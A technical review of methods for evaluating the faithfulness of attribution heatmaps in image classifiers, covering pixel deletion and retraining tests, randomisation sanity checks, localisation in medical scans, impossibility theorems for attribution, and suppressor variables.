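On 5,040 photographs from each of three collections, layer-wise relevance propagation produced the largest drop. Deconvolution, an older method that sends a signal backwards through the network and discards negative values, came second. Gradients came last, and on one collection they did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the photographs coming from a different source than the network's training images.

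### What to put in place of a region

A black square also makes a photograph unlike anything in the network's training data, which may be enough to lower the score. Petsiuk and colleagues recognised this problem. They warn that the network may classify an oval patch restored on a plain background as a balloon, so they used a blurred background for insertion. For deletion they kept a constant colour, because a good classifier could often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

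Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the original network had failed largely because it had not been trained on such pictures.

Their remedy was remove and retrain (ROAR). For each attribution method, they replaced the pixels it ranked as most relevant in every training and test image, trained five new networks from scratch, and measured accuracy. If a method finds the informative pixels, accuracy should drop sharply. Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant of the gradient that drops negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass) did no better than random selection or a simple edge filter. SmoothGrad-Squared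 and VarGrad, which combine the heatmaps of 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than random selection.

These results are weaker evidence against the basic methods than they seem, because ROAR tests a newly trained network, while an expert checking a decision wants to know about the network that made it. For the boat classifier that relied on water, a faithful heatmap marks the water. Once the water is removed, a new network can learn to recognise hulls, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful heatmap scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network changes and that redundant inputs can hide a drop in accuracy, but they argue that a drop, when it occurs, is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative.

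The experiment Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining shows the same difference. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested a ranking that put the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking, but with retraining it held until the informative features began to be removed. They count this as a success for ROAR. But the features in this data share strong noise, and a linear model fitted to the data uses the 12 uninformative features to subtract that noise from the other four, so the original model did depend on the features ranked first. Retraining measures what information the data contain, which matters for choosing features but does not show whether a ranking is faithful to a given classifier.

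### Filling in from the neighbours

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in ROAR. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, a good heatmap marks the object and the test blanks it out, but the new network can still infer the answer from the position of the blank. To measure how much the blanks reveal, they trained a network on the shapes of the blanked areas alone, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For one heatmap method, this network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. This leak may explain how basic methods could do worse than random selection in ROAR, since a bird-shaped blank still reveals the bird, unlike randomly scattered dots.

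Their solution is to make the removed pixels hard to spot. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours all have the value 100 and the diagonal ones 40, the new pixel gets 80 before noise. Where neighbours are missing too, a program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

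Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods in several ways and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
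| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a constant colour, a method's rank depended almost entirely on the test procedure. For example, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients was the worst of four related methods when the most relevant pixels were removed first and the best when the least relevant were removed first. Filling from neighbouring pixels removed most of this disagreement and made retraining unnecessary, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Agreement was still only about 0.6, but Rong and colleagues point out that a method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones, so perfect agreement may not be desirable. The filling also works best when the missing pixels are scattered. If a whole ship is removed,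 averaging the surrounding water leaves a smooth patch that doesn't look like real sea.

Even without the leak, ROAR scores depend on more than faithfulness. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing alone brought a heatmap's result level with those of Grad-CAM and another smooth method. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommends reporting how smooth the heatmaps are. More recent work tries to replace the missing content with something realistic. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), for instance, regenerates the input and compares the result with random deletions of the same number of items.

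### Breast scans with four kinds of blank

The choice of replacement can determine whether any method appears to work. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested this on a breast MRI classifier that uses a DINOv3 vision transformer. Their dataset has 1,022 scans, each of one breast, labelled no lesion, benign or malignant, and they kept 116 for testing. They compared seven attribution methods and removed patches in four ways. Three overwrite the patch with a fixed value (black, white or the darkest value in the scan). The fourth, attention masking, blocks the patch inside the transformer, so that other patches can't use information from it and nothing replaces it.

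The table gives the deletion areas for some of the methods. A lower area is better. Gradient attention rollout adds gradients to attention rollout to make it specific to a class, and Grad-SAM weights the attention maps by gradients.

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
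| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Every method is about as good as chance in the black column, but Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout are clearly better than a random order under attention masking. The "black" value lay far outside the range of the real scans, so a few black patches in any position were probably enough to disrupt the network. Someone who had used only black patches would have concluded that none of the heatmaps was faithful.

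Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement, but their results support a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout change order between replacements, but the differences are well within the margins of error, and both do better than the other methods with every replacement. HiResCAM, designed as a more faithful version of Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, did worse than Grad-CAM on this transformer with all four replacements.

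Much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from explaining one class at a time. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its heatmaps over the three classes, its area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline of 0.512. This matters when comparing Grad-CAM with plain attention maps, which are the same for every class. The classifier was weak, with 57% accuracy. The test is still valid because a heatmap can be faithful to a weak classifier, but the ranking of the methods may differ for a better one.

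### Randomising the network

A heatmap should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the heatmap after each step with the original. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

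The heatmaps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop's heatmaps hardly changed, even after randomizing all the weights had erased everything the network had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that such heatmaps cannot help debug a model, and that judging heatmaps by eye easily misleads people.

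Whether integrated gradients passes the test depends on whether the researcher keeps the signs of the pixel scores. The outline of a bird remained visible in the heatmap long after the upper layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, stayed similar. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the correlation for integrated gradients fell close to zero after the first layer. The outline stays visible because the method multiplies slopes by pixel values, so the heatmap still resembles the image when the slopes are random.

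The test result also depends on the task. In a photograph of a single bird, a trained network relies on the bird and an edge detector also marks the bird, so similar heatmaps are expected. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop marked that object, and its heatmaps for trained and random networks looked different, so it passed this version of the test.

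Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised a more basic objection. The usual similarity measure is low when two heatmaps vary independently of each other, so a method that ignores the network and produces new random noise each time would get an excellent result. Gradients in ReLU networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they do so well on these checks.

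Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, so the heatmap should leave it blank. When they randomised the layers above the twelfth in VGG-16, an older convolutional network, heatmaps from relevance propagation still marked the outline of a fish and left out the lake. In ResNet-34, where connections bypass some layers, the class scores themselves often remained correlated with the original scores after one layer was randomised.

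Several of these researchers developed relevance propagation, which had done poorly in the randomisation test, so they had a stake in the outcome. Their point about noise is still correct, and anyone can check it. It means that methods can't be ranked by how much their heatmaps change. The argument about lower layers is weaker once every layer is random. If a heatmap looks the same for a trained network and a fully random one, on a task where the two should differ, it still gives a user no information about what the network learned.

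The two kinds of test can also contradict each other. When Binder and colleagues blurred regions in order of relevance, Guided Backprop and several forms of relevance propagation clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of the randomisation result. This is possibly because any classifier is likely to need the edges of a prominent object. A map that ignored the network could then do well on deletion by marking those edges, so a random order is too weak a comparison. Hooker and colleagues added an edge filter as a stronger one. *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, combines insertion and deletion under two kinds of removal with weight randomisation, and uses a fixed central map as a control.

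### Marking the lesion and using the lesion

Many studies grade heatmaps by localisation, or how much they fall on a region that a person has marked. Localisation is easy to measure and to explain to a doctor. But it penalises heatmaps that correctly show a classifier relying on an object's surroundings, such as the road under a car in an example from Petsiuk and colleagues.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, compared two networks that name the type of tumour in a brain scan. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, with radiologists' outlines of the tumours. They trained one network normally and the other to also make the Grad-CAM heatmap of a flipped or cropped scan match the original scan's heatmap, flipped or cropped in the same way. Neither network used the outlines in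 training.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra goal |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Heatmap's highest point on the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of relevance on the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of larger regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

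Localisation clearly improved, but the three removal tests gave conflicting results on faithfulness. This is good evidence that neither property can be used to measure the other. It is weaker evidence about which network has the more faithful heatmaps, because deletion areas from different networks are hard to compare. For a picture with a ship in each half, the correct heatmap is an equal split for both min(1, x₁ + x₂) and (x₁ + x₂)/2. Removing the halves one by one gives scores of 1, 1, 0 for the first classifier and 1, 0.5, 0 for the second. The areas, 0.75 and 0.5, differ because the classifiers do, even though the heatmaps are identical.

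In both networks, most of the relevance lay outside the tumour, and this may accurately reflect what the networks relied on. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan without the tumour, partly because of how people selected the slices. For pituitary tumours, the network with ordinary training was correct about 95% of the time, although the heatmap's highest point fell on the tumour in only 7% of cases.

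Some developers nevertheless treat localisation as faithfulness. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) train language models that accept images to answer questions, and reward them when a large share of the relevance falls inside a box drawn by a person. They concede that their heatmaps, chosen for speed, "may not be the most faithful ones", although the maps compared well with other methods in deletion tests. The reward creates another problem because the maps count only each image patch's direct contribution to the answer. Training could move that contribution into the box while the model continued to use the background indirectly. Once training rewards overlap with the box, high overlap is no longer independent evidence that the model uses the right part of the image.

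### When a heatmap misses a cancer

If a heatmap misses a tumour, either the heatmap is wrong or the classifier did not use the tumour. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tried to separate these possibilities for mammograms. Dense breast tissue appears white, as many cancers do, and can hide them. The study used 15 convolutional classifiers, five for each of three network designs, and 1,345 mammogram views with a malignant lesion. The highest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell on or near the lesion in 44% of dense breasts and 58% of others.

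A large lesion is easier to hit by luck, so Jaheen also used a measure that corrects for size:

lift = log₂ (relevance per pixel inside the lesion ÷ relevance per pixel in the rest of the breast)

If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and gets 10% of the relevance, the ratio is about 5.4 and the lift about 2.4 bits. An even heatmap has a lift of 0, whatever the lesion size. For Grad-CAM, the average lift was 0.86 bits lower in dense breasts, which corresponds to a ratio about 45% lower.

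Much of this gap came from differences in lesion type. Calcifications (clusters of tiny specks) were more common in the dense breasts and harder to localise than solid lumps. After adjustment for lesion type and other differences between the cases, the gap shrank to 0.15 bits for Grad-CAM and disappeared for integrated gradients. A gap of 0.56 bits remained for occlusion, mostly because of one network design. However, a more flexible adjustment left no significant gap for any method.

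Jaheen's controls are better evidence about faithfulness than the gap between dense and other breasts is on its own. Heatmaps from networks with random weights showed no such gap, so it depended on what the networks had learned. A map of conspicuous spots made without a classifier was also worse in dense breasts, but the difference was smaller than for the heatmaps. After correction for multiple tests, the heatmaps' larger difference was statistically clear only for occlusion.

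In the most direct control, Jaheen filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compared the drop in the classifier's score with the drop after filling areas of the same shape elsewhere. The classifiers were less accurate in dense breasts and relied less on the lesion there, so a faithful heatmap should mark it less strongly in those patients. Removing pixels in order of relevance, using the neighbour-filling method of Rong and colleagues, gave a positive result in 94% to 99% of views, so the heatmaps were at least partly faithful. The study covers only one set of digitised films, and every image contained a lesion that a radiologist had found. Even so, its design is a better model than a localisation score alone, because it tests the classifier's use of the lesion independently of the heatmap.

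### Whether removal can judge other kinds of explanation

Deletion and insertion define importance by removal, as do some of the methods they evaluate. In RISE, the importance of a pixel λ in an image I is

S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]

where M is a random mask that hides parts of the image, I ⊙ M is the masked image, and E is the average over all masks that leave λ visible. Petsiuk and colleagues then compared RISE with other methods by masking pixels and recording the score, so a good result was to be expected. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes the same point about language models. A method that sets features to zero and measures the effect should in theory be the upper bound on such tests when they track the same output.

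*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that, in networks that label every pixel of an image, heatmaps made by altering regions did best on deletion, while broader heatmaps based on gradients did best on insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also reports that sharp heatmaps suit deletion and spread-out ones suit insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the heatmap directly for the areas under the deletion and insertion curves. Because this method is built to score high on these two tests, only a different test could provide new support for it.

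Samek and colleagues denied that their test favoured relevance propagation, because the test assumes only that a good heatmap ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification. They were right about the formula, but less fair to gradients. They wrote that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem", and then counted its low score as evidence of a worse explanation. The low score shows that gradients are a poor guide to which regions to remove, but the gradients may still be correct.

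A method can also do poorly on a test that uses the same operation. Suppose a picture has four regions, two with a ship and two with only sky, and the classifier is again min(1, x₁ + x₂). Occlusion gives all four regions zero, so their order is arbitrary, and the deletion area averages 0.71 over all possible orders. The Shapley value gives each ship 0.5 and each sky region zero, so the ships are removed first. The scores are then 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the area is 0.375, the lowest possible. The deletion test removes regions cumulatively, so a method that considers combinations of regions can beat one that hides them one at a time.

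A removal test can therefore judge any heatmap used to decide which regions are necessary for a prediction, however the method computes its scores. Relevance propagation gave each ship in the ship network either 0.5 or 0, depending on the rule. The 0.5 result does better on the deletion test, because a heatmap of zeros leaves the order of deletion to chance. This is a practical reason to leave the bias out of the rule, but only if the heatmap is used to choose which regions to cover up.

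## What can be inferred from a highlighted region

A heatmap can do well on faithfulness tests and still mislead people. Suppose a method computes exactly what it was designed to compute, and its heatmap highlights the hull of a ship. One reader concludes that a slightly brighter hull would have raised the score, and another that the hull by itself is evidence of a ship. Either conclusion may be true, but neither follows from the heatmap.

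### Equal scores, opposite slopes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine how much attribution scores reveal about a classifier's response to changes near the input. They consider methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output and the average baseline output. It is linear if, whenever the classifier is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole classifier. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of approximations to the Shapley value, have both properties.

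With one feature and a single baseline x′, completeness requires the score to be f(x) − f(x′), whatever the function does between those two points. Suppose x is the brightness of a region, with 0 for the black baseline and 1 for the photograph. The table shows four possible classifiers.

| f(x) from 0 to 0.5 | f(x) from 0.5 upwards | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
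| x | x | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 4x | 3 − 2x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 − 2x | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| −2x | 2x − 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

Integrated gradients gives the region a score of 1 for both of the first two classifiers, but brightening it slightly raises the first output and lowers the second. The scores match because the method averages the slopes along the path, and the average of 4 and −2 is 1. The classifiers 4x and 2 differ only below 0.5, so they respond identically to any small change at the input, yet their scores have opposite signs. In the last row, the score is zero, although the output is more sensitive to brightness than in the first row.

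Each of these scores correctly gives how much the output would fall if the region turned black. But when several features interact, a score may not equal that drop. In the photograph with a ship in each half, each half gets 0.5, but hiding only one doesn't change the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes classifiers in which the only feature relevant to the prediction has an exact SHAP score of 0.

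Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and others concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. That conclusion may be correct, but a near-zero Shapley value is not enough to establish it.

### No better than a coin

The theorem generalizes the result in the table. Someone wants to use only the attribution scores to decide between two hypotheses about a feature, for instance that raising it slightly would increase the output or that it would decrease it. For any decision rule they might use, Bilodeau and colleagues measure the probability that the rule is right under each hypothesis, taking the worst case over all models under consideration. For any complete and linear attribution method, these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which is also the total for tossing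 a coin (0.5 and 0.5) or always giving the same answer (1 and 0).

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line segments further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

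The proof works much like the table. It fixes the desired behaviour near the input, then changes the function further out until the difference from the baseline gives the desired score. Any score is therefore compatible with any local behaviour. The result also holds for groups of features, so it covers regions as well as single pixels.

The theorem does not apply to gradients because they do not depend on a distant baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. The blank gradient heatmap for a ship score at its maximum therefore correctly shows that the score is not sensitive to small changes in the input.

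### Tests on trained networks

Training may never produce the awkward functions that the proof relies on, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five datasets of tabular records, such as credit applications and chemical analyses of wine, and three of small images of digits, clothing and everyday objects. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and examined 20 test inputs. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded the outputs, and checked whether the attribution scores could have predicted which way the output changed or whether it was unusually sensitive to the feature.

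SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On images, all five methods performed about as well as random guessing.

The image result is weak evidence about how people use heatmaps, because each test concerned a single pixel and people look at regions. One pixel barely affects the output of most image classifiers. When Bilodeau and colleagues tried changes below 1% of the range, the output sometimes did not change within the computer's precision. The experiment does not show how well the total score of a region, such as a ship's hull, predicts the effect of altering the whole region.

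### Worst cases and ordinary classifiers

A defender of these methods can reply that the theorem concerns worst cases. A method that fails for some functions in a very large class may still work for nearly all the classifiers that people train.

Bilodeau and colleagues use a family of simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. With n = 2, an input of 1, and baseline values with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the slope at the input is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.4a − 1. The two have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

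The paper states that for this family the share of cases where the signs differ is always between 25% and 50%, but the conditions it gives are too loose. A baseline fixed at 0.75 also meets them, and the signs then differ only about 2% of the time. So attribution can mislead on average even in simple models, but how often depends heavily on the baseline. The case against relying on these scores for typical image classifiers is therefore less complete than the theorem suggests.

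Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that how much an explanation reveals depends on which functions we assume the classifier could be. They start with all the candidate functions that match the classifier's output for one input. An explanation is informative if it narrows these down to a less complex set, meaning one less able to fit random labels. If the classifier is known to be linear, its gradient is very informative, because the output and the slope together determine the whole function. But if the function may also have tiny, steep ripples, the slope at one point may reflect a ripple and reveal nothing about the overall trend.

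Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative when the classifier could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative when it could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if the user knows that the function's slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP becomes informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. They analyze tabular data and leave the consequences for images to later work.

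The defence of heatmaps therefore depends on facts that a heatmap does not show. A developer may be able to show that a classifier is smooth, or that its explanation stays valid for similar inputs, but a patient who sees one heatmap cannot check either. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such facts along with the explanation. They doubt that current methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act without this disclosure.

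Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then changing the input and running the classifier again. Their example tests whether changing ten pixels by 5% can alter the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach cannot cover every possible change to a large region.

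Most users have a narrower question, such as whether a network would still report disease if a speck of dust were removed from the image. They can answer it by filling in the spot and running the network again, which no theorem about attribution rules out.

### A region that reveals nothing about the label

Even someone who knows exactly how a classifier reacts to a region may misunderstand why it uses the region. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, first released in 2024, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) say that explanation methods should have the statistical association property, which means that they give a feature a non-zero score only when it is statistically associated with the label. Two variables are associated when knowing one changes the probabilities for the other.

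Many explanation methods can highlight a feature that is statistically independent of the label, even when the model has only two features. Suppose the label Y and the feature X₂ are independent, and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best linear model adds the two features, because X₁ + X₂ = Y. If Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, then X₁ = −2. The model's score of 1 is the sum of −2 from X₁ and 3 from X₂, so X₂ contributes 3 points even though it cannot help predict the label by itself.

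Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the label, but it lets the model remove noise from a feature that does. For example, suppose diseased tissue looks darker in a medical scan, but the brightness of every spot also depends on the exposure. A nearby patch of healthy tissue reveals the exposure, so a good classifier compares the suspicious spot with that patch. A correct heatmap therefore also marks the healthy patch. Haufe and colleagues mention lighting, weather and objects that block the view as possible suppressors in photographs.

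Their other example has imperfect noise removal. Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, X₁ is Y plus noise, and X₂ is noise alone. The two noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The weights of the best classifier satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 for X₁ and −0.71 for the suppressor when scaled so that their squares add up to 1, a ratio of −1.01. The suppressor has the larger weight in absolute terms, though a classifier that used it alone would do no better than chance. Including it with X₁ raises the best possible accuracy from about 87% to 97%.

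In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the scores that many methods give in this example. Most of these methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME, assign importance to the suppressor. Kindermans and colleagues had already shown that relevance propagation reduces to the weights in linear models. The table shows the results of three of the measures for the example.

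| Measure | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, which is also the gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Rise in mean squared error when the weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Covariance with the classifier's score | 0.91 | 0 |

The middle row is a simple version of pixel-flipping, so the suppressor also scores as important on the usual test of faithfulness. This is correct about the classifier, because removing X₂ makes its predictions worse. The 12 uninformative features in the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining were also suppressors.

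Only the covariance gives X₂ a score of zero. The Pattern method, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings, uses this covariance. It scores a feature by how much the feature varies with the model's output across the data, not by the weight the model gives it.

It is unclear how often suppressors distort real heatmaps. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that many methods failed to reject suppressors, but notes that the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

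### Simple models have the same problem

Both examples use linear models with two weights, so the difficulty does not come from the model being a black box. Haufe and colleagues use them to argue against the idea that a simple model is interpretable by itself. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model subtracts the part of the blood pressure reading that age explains, so it gives age a negative weight. Someone who reads the weights may wrongly conclude that old age protects against the disease. Rudin's short score sheets can be misread in the same way, though Haufe and colleagues grant that a model with few features leaves fewer to investigate.

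Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example with numbers. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes, and the reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate eaten, and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. In their example, 15% of patients have diabetes, breakfast is unrelated to the disease, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. For a reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is over 90% if C is 60, but under 3% if C is 100, because a big breakfast already accounts for the high reading. The Shapley values for carbohydrate are accordingly negative for large breakfasts. It would be absurd to conclude that a large breakfast prevents diabetes, but nothing in the scores rules this out. One has to know how food affects blood glucose.

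### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Baehrens and colleagues addressed this kind of objection in a 2009 appendix, where they noted that their gradients "explain the model, which in turn may or may not capture the true situation". On this view, the 3 points for X₂ are not a mistake, because the model adds X₂ to its score and changing X₂ while keeping X₁ fixed changes the result.

Researchers who use Shapley values have had a similar debate about how to fill in a hidden feature. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if it detects a ship's hull and 0 otherwise. Half the photographs show both a hull and a wake, and the rest show neither. A photograph with both scores 0.5 above average. The interventional Shapley value fills in hidden features without regard to the visible ones, and gives the hull 0.5 and the wake 0. The conditional version fills them in based on what usually accompanies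 the visible ones. Since a wake always appears with a hull in these photographs, each gets 0.25, although the classifier doesn't use the wake.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Janzing and others recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, while Aas and others prefer the conditional one for risk management because the interventional version tests the model on unrealistic inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application, and reports that one version worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) prefers the interventional version for a court and the conditional one for a hospital.

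This is a sensible way to settle the hull example, but it does not solve the problem of suppressors. In the breakfast example, conditional Shapley values still assigned credit to the carbohydrate.

Whether the 2009 reply succeeds also depends on what the heatmap is for. It works well for predicting when a classifier will fail. A classifier that relies on the healthy patch to correct for exposure may go wrong if a hospital starts cropping that patch out of its scans. A heatmap that marks the patch helps predict this failure, whereas a method with the statistical association property would leave the patch blank and hide the dependence.

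When a heatmap assigns relevance to healthy tissue, a doctor checking the diagnosis can tell that the network used that tissue, but not whether the network misclassified the tissue as a tumour or used it to correct for exposure. The doctor therefore can't reject the diagnosis based on the heatmap alone. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about hiring, where a model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be discriminating or may be removing the influence of sex from another feature.

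The reply doesn't help with discovering facts about the world. Baehrens and colleagues drew conclusions about real steroids from their explanations, despite their caution in the appendix. Laboratory work supports their conclusion about epoxides, but without similar evidence, their conclusion about nitrosamines is only a hypothesis. Correlated features make such conclusions harder to draw, and neighbouring pixels are usually correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable across different trained models.

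Knowing which region a classifier relied on does not justify changing that region to change the real outcome. For example, changing a symptom may lower a model's estimate of disease without curing the patient.

Haufe and colleagues argue that explaining only the model's function is not enough even for finding faults in a model. Such an explanation can still show that the model depends on a feature, which is often what an auditor needs to know first. Haufe and colleagues are right that it cannot show why the model uses the feature, and a repair may depend on the reason.

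Their statistical association property is also too strict for some non-linear classifiers, such as the earlier one that detects whether the two halves of an image match. If each half is 0 or 1 at random, one half alone gives no information about whether they match. The property would therefore require a score of zero for both halves, although together they determine the label. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that examining features one at a time is insufficient for this reason.

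### Attempts at a repair

Martin and Haufe's own method, cc-Shapley, evaluates features together but adds causal knowledge. It measures the importance of one feature as if someone had set the values of the others, rather than merely observed them. Setting a patient's glucose reading would give no information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrate gets a score of zero in that context. The method still uses the amount of carbohydrate to interpret the glucose reading, but attributes the gain to glucose.

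This requires knowing which variables cause which, and it takes a lot of computation when there are many features. Martin and Haufe also note that a causal diagram assumes each variable has a fixed meaning. Their method therefore cannot work directly on pixels, because the same pixel may show a hull in one photograph and the sky in the next.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the Pattern method to single predictions of non-linear classifiers. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

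1. Approximate the classifier near the input by a linear model, for instance with LIME.
2. Take training examples and give more weight to those that resemble the input.
3. Score each feature by how strongly it varies with the linear model's output across those examples.

The third step uses the linear model's output instead of the true labels, so that the result still concerns the classifier.

In a small test case, the label depends on whether two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign. The classifier sees x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is a disturbance. An ideal classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which removes the disturbance. At s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and d = 3, the slopes for the three features are 2, 1 and −1, so a gradient-based explanation assigns the suppressor x₃ as much importance as x₂. The PatternLocal score of x₃ is the sum of its covariances with the three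 features, each multiplied by that feature's slope. If d has variance v and each signal has variance 1, the sum is 2v − v − v = 0. The same calculation gives 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. These scores are exact only if the nearby examples have the same covariances as the full data, but in a simulation the average score of x₃ was also close to zero.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images where the correct region was known. Each image had simple geometric shapes on a noisy background. In some versions, the noise was correlated between neighbouring pixels, which turned parts of the background into suppressors. PatternLocal marked the shapes better than the other attribution methods in the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, it did no better than simple edge filters that don't use the classifier, and sometimes did worse.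 On brain scans with artificial lesions, its heatmaps matched the lesions better than LIME's in the examples shown, and the edge filters failed because the lesions had no sharp outlines.

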